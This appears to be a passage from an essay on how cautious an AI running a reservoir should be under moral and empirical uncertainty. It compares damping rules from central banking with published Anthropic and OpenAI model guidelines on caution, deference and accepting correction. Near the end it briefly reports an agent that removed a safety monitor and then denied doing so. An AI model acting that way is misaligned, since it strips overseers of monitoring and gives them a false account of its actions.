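An AI that everyone trusted to cover the whole average shortage would release 100 megalitres and have an average loss of 25. When farmers hoard at a rate of 2, the cautious AI releases a third more water and has more than twice the loss. When they hoard at a rate of 5, the shortfall never settles.

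Dupraz and colleagues point out a related danger for central banks. A bank that tries to be cautious can end up with its interest rate at the lowest possible level, and must then turn to tools that it would not otherwise have needed and whose effects it knows least about. The AI would face a similar problem if it drained the reservoir early and had to improvise in August.

All this depends on farmers predicting the AI well and having somewhere to store water.

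### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Users can predict an AI more easily when its developer publishes its instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions that address caution, though not specifically for dams.

Anthropic attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to overtly or subtly harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values into good actions. An AI may notice that it lacks knowledge and estimate how much that matters. But it gets no such warning when a value is subtly wrong, so the error would add nothing to the s² in Brainard's formula. This helps explain why Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude's own sense of doubt to make it cautious. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic wants people to keep monitoring and correcting its models because current ones may have flawed beliefs, gaps in their values or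 a poor grasp of context.

In everyday conduct, Anthropic asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour, even when a chain of moral reasoning points elsewhere. It also asks for special caution about destructive actions, because the moment before such an action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. But Anthropic recognises that waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to ask somebody its question, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working productively in the meantime.

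OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. One reason, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models take increasingly consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model, which OpenAI now calls GPT, must still accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and that its judgement doesn't take precedence over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing it. No instruction in a conversation can override this principle. GPT must also cooperate when authorised people want to monitor, correct or stop it.

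OpenAI also restricts side effects. GPT needs explicit, specific permission before imposing a much larger burden on the user than the request naturally implies, or harming other people beyond what social norms allow. In August nobody could override this principle, but since October users have been able to waive it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

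When a request is unclear, GPT should try to satisfy every plausible reading and, if it can't, ask or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may predict that a user would regret sending an angry email and can say so, but it should not act as if the user had already decided not to send it.

| Instruction | Developer | Result that supports it | Where the support gives out |
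|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to conventional behaviour | Anthropic | Damping towards a customary action | The custom is harmful |
| Pause before destructive actions | Anthropic | Asking pays when one error is much worse | The answer is slow and harm is growing |
| Get permission for large side effects | OpenAI | The do-nothing guarantee with several targets | The baseline is bad, or nobody has defined it |
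| Satisfy every plausible reading | OpenAI | Mixing pays when returns diminish | The readings conflict |
| Leave the user's final choice to the user | OpenAI | A robot gains by asking a reliable human | The user has no settled preference |
| Accept that confident judgements can be wrong | OpenAI | Copies share errors, and missing values raise no doubt | The people in charge make the same mistake |

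The pairings in this table are inferences, and neither company cites Brainard or robust control. Only the instruction to keep to conventional behaviour resembles Brainard's formula, because it pulls an action towards a baseline. Most of the other instructions set a threshold at which the AI should stop and consult somebody. A threshold is easier to follow and check than a formula, but it can make behaviour change abruptly, as worst-case planning does.

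The two companies also start from different baselines. Anthropic's is what people would ordinarily expect, while OpenAI's rule on side effects starts from what the request implies. At the dam, the conventional course is probably today's schedule of 120 megalitres. An operator who types "help the farms through the week" has implied a departure from that schedule, but the AI doesn't know how much of a burden on the fish the request covers.

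Anthropic's guidance on delay fits the growing shortfall better than OpenAI's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's principle of minimising harm as respecting firm boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A strict reading would leave out the consequences of waiting. OpenAI does tell GPT to show users the trade-off between cost, speed and quality where needed, so GPT could mention how a delay would affect the pools.

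In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave its model a useful test for when to ask: work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intentions and goals, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. At the dam, the best release is 10 blocks if each is worth 1 point and 3.3 if each is worth 3, so the AI has good reason to ask the operators which value is right. It would not need to ask if both views led to the same release.

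Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. Written guidance also does not guarantee behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that only a week earlier the company had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

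### Should the AI damp by default?

Suppose the developer wants a simple default for cases like this and proposes that the AI always do 80% of what its best estimates recommend.

In its favour, the rule does little harm when it is unnecessary. If each block really is worth 2 points, releasing 80 megalitres instead of 100 leaves a squared miss of 4, and the AI can make up the shortfall later. The rule also limits the damage from the AI's largest mistakes, which are the ones people most want to prevent. Copies of the AI would all make such a mistake at the same time, and none would have a reason to suspect it. Montiel Olea and colleagues also recommend damping to central banks because it limits the worst outcomes.

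But their rule fits the cut to the strength of the evidence, unlike a flat 80%. In the dam's numbers, the flat cut lowers average loss by 5 points if the moral doubt is real and raises it by 4 if it isn't, so it is worth making only if the chance that the doubt is real exceeds four in nine. A smaller cut would be worth making at a lower chance, which is a reason to fit the cut to the doubt rather than drop it.

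The objection from delay is harder to answer. If the operators need two weeks to reply, an AI that sticks to 80 megalitres has an average loss of about 262, against 123 for the best release. Even releasing 100 megalitres, which ignores the moral doubt, would be better, with a loss of 193. A defender could add an exception for growing harm, which would help. But an AI that wants to act boldly can nearly always find some growing harm, so someone else should confirm the growth where there is time.

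The developer could instead let the AI's caution shrink as it learns, as Ganguly and Křetínský propose. When the only possible outcomes are one good outcome and one catastrophe, their method amounts to averaging over only the worst share of cases. If an agent estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe and its remaining uncertainty lets the imagined opponent add 15 percentage points, it plans for a 20% chance. That is the average chance of catastrophe over the worst quarter of cases. As the uncertainty disappears, the share being averaged grows from a quarter to all cases.

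An agent on a bridge can learn by watching whether the bridge is safe, but observation doesn't reduce moral doubt in the same way. An AI that tied its caution to moral doubt might therefore stay cautious for good unless people told it more about what they value. Defenders of a permanent default may see this as an advantage, since an AI that has stopped doubting its values hasn't necessarily got them right. But every shortfall caused by undue caution would then be permanent too, and farmers would have every season to learn how to exploit that caution.

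Unlike Brainard's formula, a flat pull towards a baseline also protects values the AI has never considered, provided the baseline treats them tolerably well. This is a better argument for the default than the one about variance, and it depends mostly on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were shut gates, for example, the pull would not protect anything that lives in the pools.

A default of 80% is too crude for this morning's decision. The AI should ask the operators how much the fish matter and whether today's schedule still has their approval. If it has no accepted baseline and expects an answer tomorrow, it should release about 82 megalitres while it waits. If the answer will take a week and it can't adjust the gates before then, it should release about 106 megalitres.
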